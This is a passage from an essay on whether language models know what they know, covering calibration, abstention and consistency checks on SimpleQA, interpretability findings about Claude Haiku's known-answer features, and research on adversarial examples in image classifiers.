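Results from Ferrando and colleagues suggest how both descriptions could be true. They found the recognition patterns in a base model, but the same patterns affected refusals in the version trained further for conversation. They infer that the later training put an existing mechanism to a new use. If the same happened with Haiku, it has a sound capacity to recognise names and a half-developed capacity to judge what it can answer, which relies too heavily on name recognition. The mistake about Karpathy would then be a successful exercise of the first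 capacity and a defective exercise of the second. In Fix's terms the imperfection is internal, because the question was ordinary and nothing outside the model interfered.

The test of persistence could show how far the mistake resembles an illusion. Suppose a user told Haiku that Karpathy did not write the paper, and Haiku then declined to name another author. If the known-answer features stayed as active as before, Haiku would resemble someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and still sees them as unequal. If the features became less active, the mistake would look more like a judgement that Haiku had revised.

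### Calibration and abstention

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so about 80% of the answers they gave a probability of 80% were right. Further training can make calibration worse. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training but less so after the later ones.

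A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still be a poor guide to when it should abstain. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. That requires discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

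Researchers measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, scores on realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had a score of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With a score of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or more.

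In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four models from the previous year on SimpleQA. In one condition, the model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and gave the first only if it judged them consistent. We can estimate from the published scores what share of all questions each model got right and what share it got wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
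|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and only a seventh of its right ones. This suggests that the model's behaviour contains a good deal of evidence about when it lacks the right answer, and that the model doesn't use this evidence when it answers only once. In the terms of the earlier tests, it often had grounds for abstaining. But a quarter of the remaining answers were still wrong.

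Telling the models about the penalty helped less. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question included the penalty, and to 0.30 when the model also used the check. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no check, each scored below zero and would have scored higher by declining every question.

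It isn't clear whether longer reasoning helps models avoid confident wrong answers. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that two models designed to reason before answering declined more questions than two comparable models that weren't, perhaps because reasoning helped them recognise what they didn't know. Yona and colleagues cite later studies in which reasoning increased false answers and made models worse at abstaining. They suggest that training rewards a model for ending its reasoning with an answer. Both results could be right if reasoning helps a model notice gaps in its knowledge and some kinds of training then discourage it from admitting them.

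### One capacity or two

Answering a question and judging whether one can answer it appear to be different capacities in a language model, since one can improve without much improvement in the other. Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate on questions with clear answers mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at telling which facts they have. The two small OpenAI models also differ in only one of these respects. They got about the same number of questions right when told to guess, but GPT-5-mini was far more willing to decline than the other.

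Lindsey and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. Strengthening the known-answer features gave Haiku no facts about Batkin but made it answer anyway. Weakening those features for Jordan presumably left Haiku's facts about him in place but made Haiku less likely to state them. If we can disturb a model's judgement about whether it can answer without changing what it has learnt, it is natural to treat these as two capacities.

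The two are nevertheless connected. When Haiku answered the question about Jordan, features for Jordan activated the known-answer features, so information about him both helped Haiku answer and suppressed the refusal. The connection is even closer in the consistency check, which detects the model's uncertainty by having it answer the question again. A person can do much the same when she tries to remember a phone number, gets a different one each time, and concludes that she has forgotten it.

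Haiku therefore fits poorly with McDowell's claim that people know what they see, and know that they see it, through a single capacity. But his claim covers only people who know something, and the evidence about Batkin and Karpathy mainly concerns noticing a lack of knowledge. The question about Jordan is closer to the cases McDowell describes, and there the features that suppressed the refusal were at least partly separate from those that supplied the answer.

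Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its internal uncertainty, so that "I am confident" means that it would probably give the same answer if asked again. This is a more modest goal than having the model report whether it knows the answer. A model could achieve it perfectly and still be wrong, and they call such an error an "honest mistake". The model would then be like the feverish shopper who correctly reports that it looks to her as if there is a green scarf on the shelf. Such a report can still help someone decide whether to check.

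### Image classifiers and misleading features

Image classifiers, programs that learn to label pictures, can also go wrong by relying on a sign that is usually reliable. Someone can alter a picture of a cat so slightly that people see no difference, yet cause a classifier to label it "deer" with high probability. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that such alterations exploit faint patterns that help to predict the label but that people ignore, whereas many researchers had taken the errors to be a malfunction.

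In one experiment, researchers altered pictures of cats so that an existing classifier classified them as deer, and then labelled them "deer". They did the same with the other kinds of picture, always shifting the label to the next kind on a list, so that every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. If it had learnt what people see in the pictures, it would have mislabelled the deer. But it did much better than chance, so it must have learnt from faint patterns that the alterations added, and these must also occur in ordinary pictures of deer.

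Later work limited the conclusion. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool a classifier, but a new classifier trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures, so some of these errors do seem to be malfunctions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues found that the faint patterns were much less useful to systems that learn from pictures without labels. The patterns may therefore be shortcuts that suit one kind of training rather than something any good system would find in pictures of deer.

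Where Ilyas and colleagues are right, the classifier that labels the cat "deer" resembles someone who succeeds at the wrong task. It detects a real pattern in the picture, and training rewarded it for doing so because that pattern went with deer in the training pictures. Brewer could say that the altered cat resembles deer in the ways relevant to this classifier, though not in the ways relevant to human vision. But the developers also trained the classifier to give the right label, and by that standard it failed, just as Haiku failed when it recognised a researcher's name and supplied somebody else's paper.
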